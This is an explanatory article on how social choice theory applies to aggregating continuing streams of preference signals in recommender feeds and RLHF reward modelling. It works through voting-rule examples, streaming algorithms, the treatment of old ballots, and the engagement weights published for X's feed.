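# Aggregating streams of user preference data in recommenders and reinforcement learning from human feedback

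## How a stream of preferences differs from an election

Social choice theory studies procedures that combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. It developed from the study of elections and committees, and took its modern form in the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could meet a few reasonable requirements. Two kinds of computer system now do a similar job on a far larger scale. Recommender systems turn clicks, likes and ratings into an ordering of posts, films or products. Developers of language models turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a score, then train the model to produce answers that score highly. A preference signal is any recorded act of this sort, treated as evidence of what someone prefers. Signals form a stream when they keep arriving, with no closing date, while the collective result is already in use.

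Few designers of these systems intend to hold a vote, but An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems carry out social choice anyway, often without anyone examining the rule on its merits. The loss function, which training minimizes, determines how conflicting signals trade off against each other, and in that sense it works as a voting rule.

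A recommender system selects, filters and personalises items for each user, usually without a search query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes software that first picks candidate items from the whole pool, then scores each by the engagement it is likely to get from the user, and finally adjusts the resulting order before displaying the items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines engagement as actions such as clicks, likes, comments, reposts and watch time. Most recommenders predict engagement from patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"), so even a personal feed is partly a collective result, and one person's clicks affect what strangers see.

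Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that can already produce fluent text. Paid annotators read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model, called the policy, towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation in this last step can turn a small gap between two scores into a large shift in the model's output. An aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model may therefore have a large effect on the policy's answers.

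Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued for applying voting theory to RLHF in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Standard RLHF assumes one true reward function, which annotators report with some noise. If annotators differ in their values, pooling their answers is an opaque form of preference aggregation. Developers decide whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the replies, whether or not they think of these as political questions. Conitzer and colleagues expect three gains from making these decisions deliberately: a fairer system, better answers on matters of fact, and wider acceptance. One of their proposals is to have a jury, rather than a single evaluator, rank the answers to a prompt, combine the rankings by an explicitly chosen rule, and train the reward model on the collective ranking. This would make the rule visible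 but multiply the labour per prompt, and it would still treat each prompt as a small election with a start and an end.

### Rules, winners and cycles

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, score or choice. In an election, each voter submits a ballot, often a ranking of all the options, and the rule operates on the full list of ballots, called the profile. Different rules can give different results on the same profile. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green.

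The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. With three colours, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Borda points | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 | loses to blue 2–3, beats green 5–0 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 | beats red 3–2, beats green 3–2 |
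| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 | loses to red 0–5, loses to blue 2–3 |

Red wins the Borda count. Read as rates, the same scores mean that people prefer red in 7 of the 10 comparisons that involve it, blue in 6 of 10 and green in 2 of 10. Yet blue beats each of the other colours head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. A majority prefers blue, but two people in five put it last, and nobody puts red last. Which colour should win is disputed. Condorcet considered how many contests an option wins, while Borda also considered the margins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists serious modern defenders of both approaches.

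Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose one person ranks red over blue over green, a second ranks green over red over blue, and a third ranks blue over green over red. Red then beats blue by two votes to one, and blue beats green and green beats red by the same margin. This is a majority cycle. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner either, since it gives every colour three points. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observe that in RLHF, chance in the training process would probably leave one colour with a slightly higher reward, and the language model would come to favour that colour without any basis in the preferences.

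Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three voting rules pick three different winners, so agreeing to respect the vote would not settle which option to choose. Four voters rank A over B over C, four A over C over B, nine B over C over A, four C over A over B, and two C over B over A. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method breaks by discarding the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

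Theorists compare rules by the principles they satisfy, often called axioms. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on which person cast which vote. Neutrality requires that if two options swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. Pareto efficiency, in the weak form that Arrow used, requires the collective ranking to place one option above another when everyone prefers it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two against each other. The Borda count violates this last principle. Suppose the two red supporters move green from second place to last, so that they now rank red over blue over green. The winner changes, with blue now on 8 points to red's 7, even though nobody has changed how they rank red against blue.

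### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow showed that with more than two options no rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of individual rankings, always return a ranking (possibly with ties, but never a cycle), satisfy weak Pareto efficiency, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and avoid having a dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). Majority voting between pairs can produce cycles, and the Borda count violates independence. The theorem assumes that people might hold any rankings. If everyone judges the options along a single line, such as how hot to make porridge, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people always yields a ranking.

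Arrow's theorem also applies to systems that output scores, such as reward models, if their inputs are only rankings or comparisons. Scores always contain a ranking because numbers cannot form a cycle, so the system must violate one of the theorem's other conditions. For the rules that people actually want, that condition is usually independence.

If people grade each option on a common scale, ordering the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated. But when one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things is not enough either, unless those strengths can be compared between people. Unlike a stream of pairwise choices, a stream of star ratings could therefore escape the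 theorem, provided four stars mean roughly the same thing to everyone who gives them.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to let the collective result be a lottery, a random choice with fixed probabilities, but the impossibility persists if people compare lotteries by expected utility. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) drops the demand that preferences over lotteries be transitive, and assumes that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better option for them. Under these assumptions, exactly one anonymous rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence. The lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats by majority in expectation. The maximal lottery picks blue with certainty in the five-person example, and each colour with probability one third in the three-person cycle. Whether people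 do compare lotteries in this way is an empirical question, and a drawback of the rule is that the collective preference can itself be cyclic.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually gets from pairwise choices to scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of option a. The model gives the probability that a person prefers a to b as

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

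The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula assumes that each option has one score that holds for everybody, so a disagreement between two people counts as noise around a shared opinion. Under this assumption, cycles can occur only by chance in a small sample. The odds must also be consistent across pairs, which they are not in the colour example. Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, which under the model would put red and green level, but all five people prefer red to green. No set of scores can therefore reproduce these preferences. Fitting the model to all fifteen comparisons (five people, three pairs each) gives a compromise, with red at about 0.31, blue at 0 and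 green at −1.24. The fitted model gives a 58 per cent chance that someone prefers red to blue, when the true share is 40 per cent. Its scores rank the colours in the same order as the Borda points, as they do in general under idealised conditions.

### What changes when the votes keep coming

Arrow's framework fixes the people and the options before anyone's preferences are known. Even recurring elections fit it badly, since each has new candidates and a somewhat different electorate, and streams of preferences fit it much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that Arrow's theorem still matters for recurring elections, because if no good method exists for voting once, then presumably none exists for voting repeatedly as the candidates and voters change.

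*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main ways RLHF differs from an election in a table, condensed below.

| | Standard social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list, such as candidates | An infinite space of prompts and answers, of which evaluators see samples |
| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, often with a full ranking from each | Evaluators who may not represent the population, each comparing a few pairs |
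| Goal | One winner, or the top few | A function that scores any answer, including unseen ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the loss of utility from choosing the wrong winner | Accuracy on new answers, or the quality of the policy trained on the scores |

A stream has no fixed list of options, so the group's ranking can change even when nobody's tastes do. Suppose only red and blue are on offer on Monday, and blue leads 3 to 2. On Tuesday green arrives, and the Borda count now puts red first, though everyone likes green less than red. New posts arrive on a feed by the minute, so a rule that violates independence can reshuffle old items whenever new ones come in. A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared with anything, by extrapolating from similar answers.

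A stream of preferences also has no fixed electorate. If two newcomers who prefer red to blue join the original five, a 3–2 majority for blue becomes a 4–3 majority for red. An election's voter roll closes on a known date, so we can at least say whose will the result expresses. In RLHF, the people who compare outputs often come from crowdwork platforms, while the result affects everyone who uses the model. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the sampling methods of citizens' assemblies to narrow the gap between these groups. In a feed, the voters and the users are the same population, but its membership keeps changing.

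Partial ballots can make the majority's favorite lose even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose each of the five people compares just one pair. The two red supporters compare red with blue, and both choose red. The three blue supporters compare red with green, and all choose red. Red has won all five comparisons and blue has lost both of its comparisons, although most of these people prefer blue. Collecting more data with the same assignment of pairs would not help. Dai and Fleisig note in their table that nothing in RLHF guarantees which evaluators see which options.

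Dai and Fleisig then restated several axioms so that they apply to scores and to unseen options, and one restatement changes the original meaning. Under their version of Condorcet consistency, the rule should score a above b when a has the higher average reward across the voter population. An average reflects how strongly people prefer each option, whereas Condorcet counted how many people preferred it. If the two red supporters prefer red to blue by 3 units each, and the three blue supporters prefer blue by 1 unit each, the average favours red by 0.6, so under the restated axiom red should score higher. That may be a sensible requirement, but it is not majority rule, and it relies on comparing strengths of preference between people, which Arrow thought meaningless.

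Their table omits how many signals each person sends and how a signal relates to what the person wants. Most importantly, it omits time. Everything in the table could be true of a data set that evaluators produced in a single afternoon, and their formal model gives every voter fixed preferences.

Voters in an election get one ballot each, while users of a website can send as many signals as they like. Suppose two users prefer red and three prefer blue. If one red supporter clicks four times and everybody else clicks once, red leads by 5 to 3. If a blue supporter clicks four times instead, blue leads by 6 to 2. Every click counts equally, but the result depends on which person clicks most, so the count satisfies anonymity for signals but not for people. Conitzer and colleagues allow that some departures from anonymity might be justified in AI development, such as giving extra weight to experienced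 evaluators. Giving people extra weight because they have more free time is harder to defend. Online, one person can also vote through several accounts, which is rarely a problem when a committee votes by a show of hands.

Voters state their preferences on a ballot, but a recommender has to infer them from behaviour such as clicks. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* illustrates the gap with a smart pantry that records what its owner eats. The owner takes the Doritos whenever they are there, so the system infers a preference for Doritos, when the owner may be eating them out of habit and would rather have something healthier. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar gap on Facebook in 2018, writing that posts close to the limit of what the site allowed drew more engagement on average, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. Moehring and colleagues rate a long comment,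 a survey reply or a purchase as much clearer evidence of what a user wants than passive scrolling or a like. The comparisons in RLHF are closer to votes, since evaluators know they are being asked for their judgment, but fatigue and a liking for long or flattering answers also affect them.

A stream of preferences has no closing date, so someone has to decide what the result is at each moment. If the two red supporters arrive first, red leads by 2 to 0 and the system serves red; once all five have come, blue leads by 3 to 2. An electoral commission would not announce the 2 to 0 count, but a feed has to act on it. The system also needs a rule for old signals. Suppose one blue supporter switches to red and sends a second signal. Counting both signals gives a tie at 3, counting only the latest gives red, and letting old signals fade gives something in between. Voting theory offers little guidance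 on which rule is right, because an election records each voter's preference at a single moment.

Time also changes what the axioms apply to. Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares the results on two preference profiles, and in Arrow's setting at least one of them is hypothetical, a record of what people might have preferred. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the two orders to correspond. His objection is much weaker for a stream, where both profiles can be real, such as last week's and this week's, and users see the ranking change from one to the other. When independence fails, they see an item drop in the ranking for reasons that have nothing to do with it or its rivals.

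The most fundamental difference is that earlier results shape later votes. Suppose a site shows visitors only the current leader and lets them click on it or leave. The two red supporters come first, and red takes the lead. The three blue supporters then see red, which they like well enough, and click on it. The final tally is 5 to 0 for red and doesn't show that most visitors preferred blue. Real feeds show more than one item, but an item's position on the page has a similar effect. Ranking also affects which items get made. Moehring and colleagues dispute Zuckerberg's description of the engagement pattern as natural, arguing that ranking by engagement encourages creators to make whatever the ranking rewards. In RLHF, Conitzer and colleagues list whether to gather more feedback during training as one of the design decisions. If developers do so with answers from the updated model, feedback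 from one round shapes the answers people evaluate in the next.

People can also use a running tally to vote tactically. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. The median would be 6 either way. Dai and Fleisig regard strategic behaviour as a less pressing concern in RLHF, because there are so many options and the output is a score rather than a single winner. That is plausible for paid annotators who never learn how others voted, but much less plausible for users of a public site, who can look up the current score before voting.

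## Voting rules computed on a stream of ballots

Real streams of preference data would be much easier to aggregate if every signal were a complete, honest ranking of a fixed list of options, and nobody's ranking depended on earlier results. The remaining difficulty would mostly be keeping track of ballots as they arrive one at a time, using limited memory, so that the system can name a winner at any moment. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams*, give the example of a website that asks visitors to rank a city's restaurants and keeps track of the best one under a fixed voting rule.

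To keep a count for every possible ranking, the site would need 3,628,800 counts for just ten restaurants. Bhattacharyya and Dey study how small a summary of the ballots can be and still identify the winner. Finding the exact winner takes a lot of memory even under plurality, which counts only first places. Once ballots far outnumber restaurants, a method that may err almost a quarter of the time still needs nearly as much memory as a full counter for every restaurant. This is because the leader may be ahead by a single ballot, so any ballot could affect the result.

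### A nearly right winner from a random sample

Bhattacharyya and Dey therefore accept a nearly right answer. With n ballots, they call an option an ε-winner if changing at most εn ballots could make it win. The true winner is always an ε-winner. In the five-person colour example with ε = 0.2, one ballot may change, so under the Borda count red and blue are both ε-winners and green is not. The method must return an ε-winner with probability at least 1 − δ.

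A random sample of ballots is enough for this, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand people can describe a country. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, states that the average of ℓ independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by t or more with probability below 2exp(−2ℓt²). For the Borda count, let the value be an option's points on a sampled ballot, divided by the maximum possible. On this scale, an option that isn't an ε-winner trails the winner by at least ε, so errors smaller than ε/3 cannot put it ahead. With m options, the chance that any of them is off by ε/3 or more is at most 2m·exp(−2ℓε²/9). Setting this equal to δ gives

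ℓ = (9 / 2ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

which is the bound in Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017). The number of voters does not appear in it. With 100 options, ε at 5 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, about 17,800 ballots suffice, whether the stream holds a million ballots or a billion. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the figure only to about 26,100, but halving ε quadruples it.

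The required sample size also depends on the voting rule. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015), Bhattacharyya and Dey show that the sample needed for plurality doesn't grow with the number of options, while their bound for instant runoff grows roughly with the cube of that number. In instant runoff, a small error about which option comes last in an early round can change every later round.

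The sample must be random across the whole stream, since the first 17,800 ballots would represent only the earliest visitors. Reservoir sampling can draw such a sample even when the stream's length is unknown. The system holds one ballot and replaces it with the i-th arrival with probability 1/i. After n arrivals, each ballot has a 1/n chance of being the one held. Running ℓ copies of this procedure gives ℓ sampled ballots.

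To save more memory, Bhattacharyya and Dey turn each sampled ballot into simpler items and count those approximately. For the Borda count, they draw one option from the ballot with probability proportional to its points. For rules based on majorities, they list every pair of options, putting the one the ballot ranks higher first. The Misra–Gries algorithm, from 1982, can then use a fixed number of labelled counters, say 99, to estimate how often each item occurs. Each arriving item adds one to its own counter, or starts a free counter if it has none. If no counter is free either, the algorithm discards the item and lowers all 99 counters by one. This cancels 100 items, so it can happen at most once per 100 arrivals, and no count falls short by more than 1 per cent of the total number of items.

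The table gives Bhattacharyya and Dey's memory bounds for finding an ε-winner, in bits, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on δ.

| Rule | Who wins | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | (1/ε) log m, or m log(1/ε) if smaller |
| Borda | Most points | m (log log m + log(1/ε)) |
| Maximin | Smallest worst head-to-head defeat | m² (log log m + log(1/ε)), or (1/ε²) m log² m if smaller |
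| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | m² (log log m + log(1/ε)), or (1/ε²) m log⁴ m if smaller |

Every rule also needs log log n bits, which is about 5 for a billion ballots. With 1,000 options and ε at 1 per cent, the formulas give roughly 1,000 bits for plurality, 10,000 for Borda and 10 million for maximin. It is unclear whether maximin needs so much more than Borda, because Bhattacharyya and Dey's lower bound for maximin grows only in proportion to m.

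### What an exact result must store

Many systems can keep exact counts, and their designers must then choose which ones to keep. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues posed this problem in *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate* (2009), for groups in which some members vote before others. *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) treats two sets of ballots as equivalent under a rule if adding the same later ballots to each always produces the same winner. The smallest adequate summary distinguishes between sets only when they are not equivalent.

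For the Borda count, the smallest summary is one running total per option. Rules based on majorities need one counter per pair of options. Each counter must record the margin as well as the winner, because two later ballots that prefer red to blue would overturn a 3–2 majority for blue but not a 5–0 one. Instant runoff needs a separate count for each option and each set of its rivals, recording how many ballots rank the option above the whole set. With ten options, Borda needs 10 totals, majority rules need 45 pair counters, and instant runoff needs about 5,000 counts.

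These differences in memory hardly matter for ten restaurants, but they do for a feed. At eight bytes per counter, a million posts take up 8 megabytes under the Borda count and about 4 terabytes under a rule that needs a counter for every pair. Low memory use is still a poor reason to choose a rule. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a rule that stores only the current winner. It fixes a priority order in advance and elects the highest-priority option that at least one voter has ranked first, so a single ballot can decide the outcome against everyone else.

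### Merging batches

Borda totals can be added across servers, and so can pair counters. If servers in Europe and Asia each tally their own ballots, adding the two tallies gives the same result as counting every ballot in one place. A voting rule is consistent if, whenever two separate groups choose the same option, the merged group chooses it too. The Borda count is consistent because if red has the most points in each group, it also has the most points in the sum.

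A scoring rule gives fixed points for each position on a ballot and elects the option with the highest total, as plurality and the Borda count do. In 1975 the economist Peyton Young proved that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity. Continuity means that enough copies of one group of voters always outweigh any other fixed group. Consistency means that if two electorates both choose red, the combined electorate does too. In outline, consistency makes the region of ballot counts where red wins convex, so flat boundaries can separate it from the regions where other options win. A flat boundary corresponds to a weighted sum of ballot counts, and the weights act as points. Neutrality then makes the points depend only on an option's position on the ballot.

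No Condorcet-consistent rule (one that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one) can satisfy consistency for single winners. An example with nine voters shows this. Monday's six voters are two copies of the three-person colour cycle, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red. Suppose the rule elects red. On Tuesday three more people vote, two ranking red over green over blue and one ranking green over red over blue, so red is Tuesday's Condorcet winner. In the merged electorate, green beats both red and blue by 5 to 4, so the rule must elect green, although red won on both days. If the rule had elected another colour on Monday, the same example would work with the colours renamed. The Borda count gives a three-way tie on Monday and elects red both on Tuesday and in the merged electorate.

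A site using such a rule could show red as the leader on Monday, receive a batch of ballots on Tuesday that red wins outright, and then replace red with green. This would look perverse to anyone following the leaderboard. A defender of Condorcet rules would reply that red led on Monday only because of a tie-break, and that comparing the two days' winners ignores how well green did against each rival.

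A rule can avoid the conflict if it outputs a whole ranking or a lottery instead of only the winners. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) shows that Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots, satisfies suitable versions of both principles. Consistency then applies only when two batches of ballots produce the same full ranking. However, finding a Kemeny ranking is computationally hard in the worst case, which is a problem if the system must update it after every ballot. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that maximal lotteries, which choose at random when majorities form a cycle, also satisfy both principles.

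### When voting makes things worse

While consistency concerns batches of ballots, participation requires that a single voter who arrives late never get a worse result by voting than by staying away. Scoring rules satisfy participation because a ballot that ranks red above blue gives red at least as many points as blue, so if red is already ahead, blue cannot overtake it.

Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, proved that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no rule can satisfy both Condorcet consistency (an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes must win) and participation (no voter gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining). Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the threshold to 12 voters using a program that searches for contradictions in logical formulas.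 They also found a rule for four options that satisfies both principles with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact threshold in that case.

For maximin, the conflict already appears with seven voters. Suppose that six people have voted on four restaurants:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |

B's worst defeat is 2–4 against A, and C's worst is 2–4 against D. A and D each have a 1–5 defeat, so B and C tie for the win. Suppose the tie-break favours B. A seventh person then ranks the restaurants A, B, C, D. B now loses to A by 2–5, while C loses to both D and B by only 3–4. C therefore wins, although the newcomer prefers B to C. If the tie-break had favoured C, a newcomer with the ranking D, C, B, A would have made B win despite preferring C.

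The conflict disappears with three options. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) recounts Moulin's proof that maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation in that case. Voters in a three-colour poll using this rule would therefore never gain by abstaining. Streams usually have many more options, and a visitor who can see the running tally can work out when abstaining would help, or wait for a better moment to vote.

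It is harder to say how often this would happen. One ballot changes each head-to-head margin by only one vote, so it cannot replace one Condorcet winner with another. The problem therefore arises only near ties and cycles, which become more common as the number of options grows. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options, but only 59 per cent with fifty.

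### What to do with old ballots

All these results give every ballot equal weight, regardless of age. One alternative is a sliding window, which counts only the latest N ballots. An exact window must store all N ballots so that it can subtract each one as it expires. Bhattacharyya and Dey avoid this by sampling at random from the latest N ballots. Their counting method must then handle removals as well as additions, which multiplies the memory by about log m · log(1/δ). The same kind of counting can also handle retracted votes.

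Exponential decay is simpler still. Before adding each new ballot, the system multiplies every running total by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.7, the newest ballot has weight 1, the one before it 0.7, then 0.49, 0.343 and about 0.24. The table applies these weights to the five people's ballots from the colour example, in two different orders.

| Weighting and order | Red against blue | Borda points, red and blue |
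|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any order | 2 to 3 | 7 and 6 |
| Decay, blue supporters first | 1.70 to 1.07 | 4.47 and 2.15 |
| Decay, blue supporters last | 0.58 to 2.19 | 3.36 and 4.38 |

With equal weights, majority rule and the Borda count disagree, as before. With decay, both rules elect red if the blue supporters vote first and blue if they vote last. The result therefore depends on the order of arrival, which violates anonymity. A decay factor of 0.7 is extreme because the two newest ballots together weigh 1.7, while all earlier ballots combined weigh at most about 1.63. Any two voters who agree about red and blue can therefore decide the contest between those candidates by voting last. Elo ratings, which chess and chatbot leaderboards have used, also depend on the order of results.

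Decay weakens the other principles less. Totals from two servers can still be merged if both are first discounted to the same moment, and an option that leads in both still leads in the sum. Under a scoring rule, decay also preserves participation at the moment of voting, because shrinking all the old totals by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, and the new ballot then helps the options the voter prefers.

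A window with a fixed number of ballots can violate participation even under the Borda count. Suppose red leads blue by one point, green is far behind, and the next ballot to expire ranks red over green over blue. A new voter who ranks green over red over blue adds one point to red's lead over blue, but pushes out the old ballot, which contributed two. Red and blue are now tied, and a tie-break could elect blue, the new voter's last choice. A window measured in days avoids this because new ballots don't push out old ones.

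Whether to discount older ballots depends on how preferences drift. Suppose 10,000 people have voted, 60 per cent of them for blue over red, and opinion then flips to 60 per cent for red. With equal weights, blue stays ahead for about another 10,000 ballots. A window of the latest 1,000 ballots switches to red after about 500 new ones. A decay factor of 0.998 is about as vulnerable to chance fluctuations as that window, but it switches after about 350. But after 1,000 new ballots, the old ones still have about 13 per cent of the weight under decay, while the window no longer includes any of them.

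If opinion had stayed at 60 per cent for blue, discounting older ballots would only have added noise. The standard error of blue's share is about half a percentage point with all 10,000 ballots and about 1.5 points with the latest 1,000. Equal weights suit stable preferences, or a result that should represent everyone who has ever voted. A window suits a sudden change that makes old ballots irrelevant, such as a restaurant changing its chef. Decay is better for gradual drift, and the rate should be higher when opinion moves faster.

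The tally can also drift because different people are voting, even if nobody has changed their mind. Discounting older ballots then gives less weight to people whose views haven't changed and more to those who vote repeatedly. Brandl and colleagues suggest that in repeated decisions over a fixed set of options, the system could store each person's preferences until that person changes them. Coworkers choosing where to have lunch, for example, wouldn't have to vote every day. This treats early and late voters equally and still responds to changes of mind, but the system has to recognise returning voters and decide when to stop counting someone who no longer visits. A site with anonymous visitors can do neither, so it can respond faster to new opinion only by giving earlier voters less weight than later ones.

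## Social feeds ranked by votes and engagement

Large social feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, rather than by counting votes already cast, as a restaurant poll does. For each user, a model predicts how likely they are to like, reply to or share a post, and a formula combines these predictions into a score. Past signals still matter because the model learned to predict from them.

The best-documented example is the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter. The company first published its ranking code in March 2023, released a rebuilt version in January 2026 and has updated it often since. In the documentation for the May release, X (2026) describes how the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts by strangers that match the user's past activity. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. It then predicts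 the probability of each possible reaction, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and computes

score = Σ weight × P(reaction)

Weights are positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a guide to the code that X released in August, each request starts with a few thousand posts, scoring narrows them to 50, and 35 are shown.

X changes the weights every few weeks. The table combines the August values with those for the early December release, which Mick lists in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

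| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Other replies had a weight of 5 in August, down from 13.5 in the 2023 formula, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes.

X's weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions the post has already received. After the August release, some users missed this distinction and divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to have any effect. With the December weights, a 1 per cent chance that the viewer will tap "not interested" cancels a 79 per cent chance of a like.

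A small change in the weights can reorder a feed. Suppose the model makes these predictions for one user and two posts:

| | Holiday photo | Political quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Score with the August weights | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Score with December's weights for likes and "not interested" | 0.068 | 0.060 |

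The quarrel ranks first in August and the photo ranks first in December, even though the user's predicted reactions are the same and the reply weight stays at 5 throughout.

Facebook made a similar series of adjustments. In 2018 it reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the internal point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment five, and a substantial comment thirty, with multipliers for how close the two people were. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook lowered the weight of the angry emoji from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half and finally to zero in 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that the last cut reduced misinformation and violent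 content in people's feeds without reducing their activity.

### A rule with a published half and a learned half

X's formula resembles a scoring rule such as the Borda count, except that the company assigns points to types of reaction, such as replies and likes, instead of positions on a ballot. But the formula adds up only a single user's likely reactions. Other people's preferences enter earlier, when the model learns from everyone's recorded behaviour, and this training determines how much one person's behaviour counts relative to another's.

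Outsiders can inspect the weights far more easily than the predictions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2023 that publishing the code would let any interested person work out what X would probably show its users. The weights alone aren't enough for that, because the order of posts also depends on the predictions, and X's May release includes only a miniature version of the trained model.

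The formula improves on the Borda count in one respect, because X designed the model so that a post's score cannot depend on which other posts are under consideration. If red outscores blue for some user, adding green doesn't change that order, at least until the model is retrained. This property resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out here because the formula uses probabilities instead of rankings, and each score concerns only one person.

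X deliberately gives up this property in later steps. In the August code, an author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent. Suppose Ann's post scores 0.10 and Ben's 0.08, so Ann's ranks higher. If Ann then publishes another post that scores 0.12, the score of her first post falls to 0.0625 and Ben's post overtakes it, even though nobody's view of either post has changed. X has a good reason to accept this reversal, because without such a penalty an author could fill the screen with near-identical posts.

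### Equal signals and equal people

Suppose a feed serves a hundred people, and each signal is a choice between a quarrel and a photo. Ten people prefer quarrels and react twenty times a day each, while the other ninety prefer photos and react once. Each day the feed records 200 signals for quarrels and 90 for photos. Quarrels get 69 per cent of the signals, though only 10 per cent of the people prefer them. They would still get more signals than photos if those ten people reacted only ten times a day each.

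A designer can reduce this imbalance in several ways:

| How the feed counts | Quarrels | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Every signal equally | 200 | 90 |
| At most five signals per person | 50 | 90 |
| The square root of each person's number of signals | 45 | 90 |
| One vote per person | 10 | 90 |

The first method gives every signal equal weight, the last gives every person equal weight, and the two in between let active people count for more, within limits. Some extra influence could be justified if people who react often care more, but they may just have more time.

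Activity on real platforms is at least as uneven as in this example. Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in the Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, found that the most active tenth of US adult users wrote 80 per cent of all tweets by US adults. Posting takes more effort than liking, so reactions may be spread more evenly across users.

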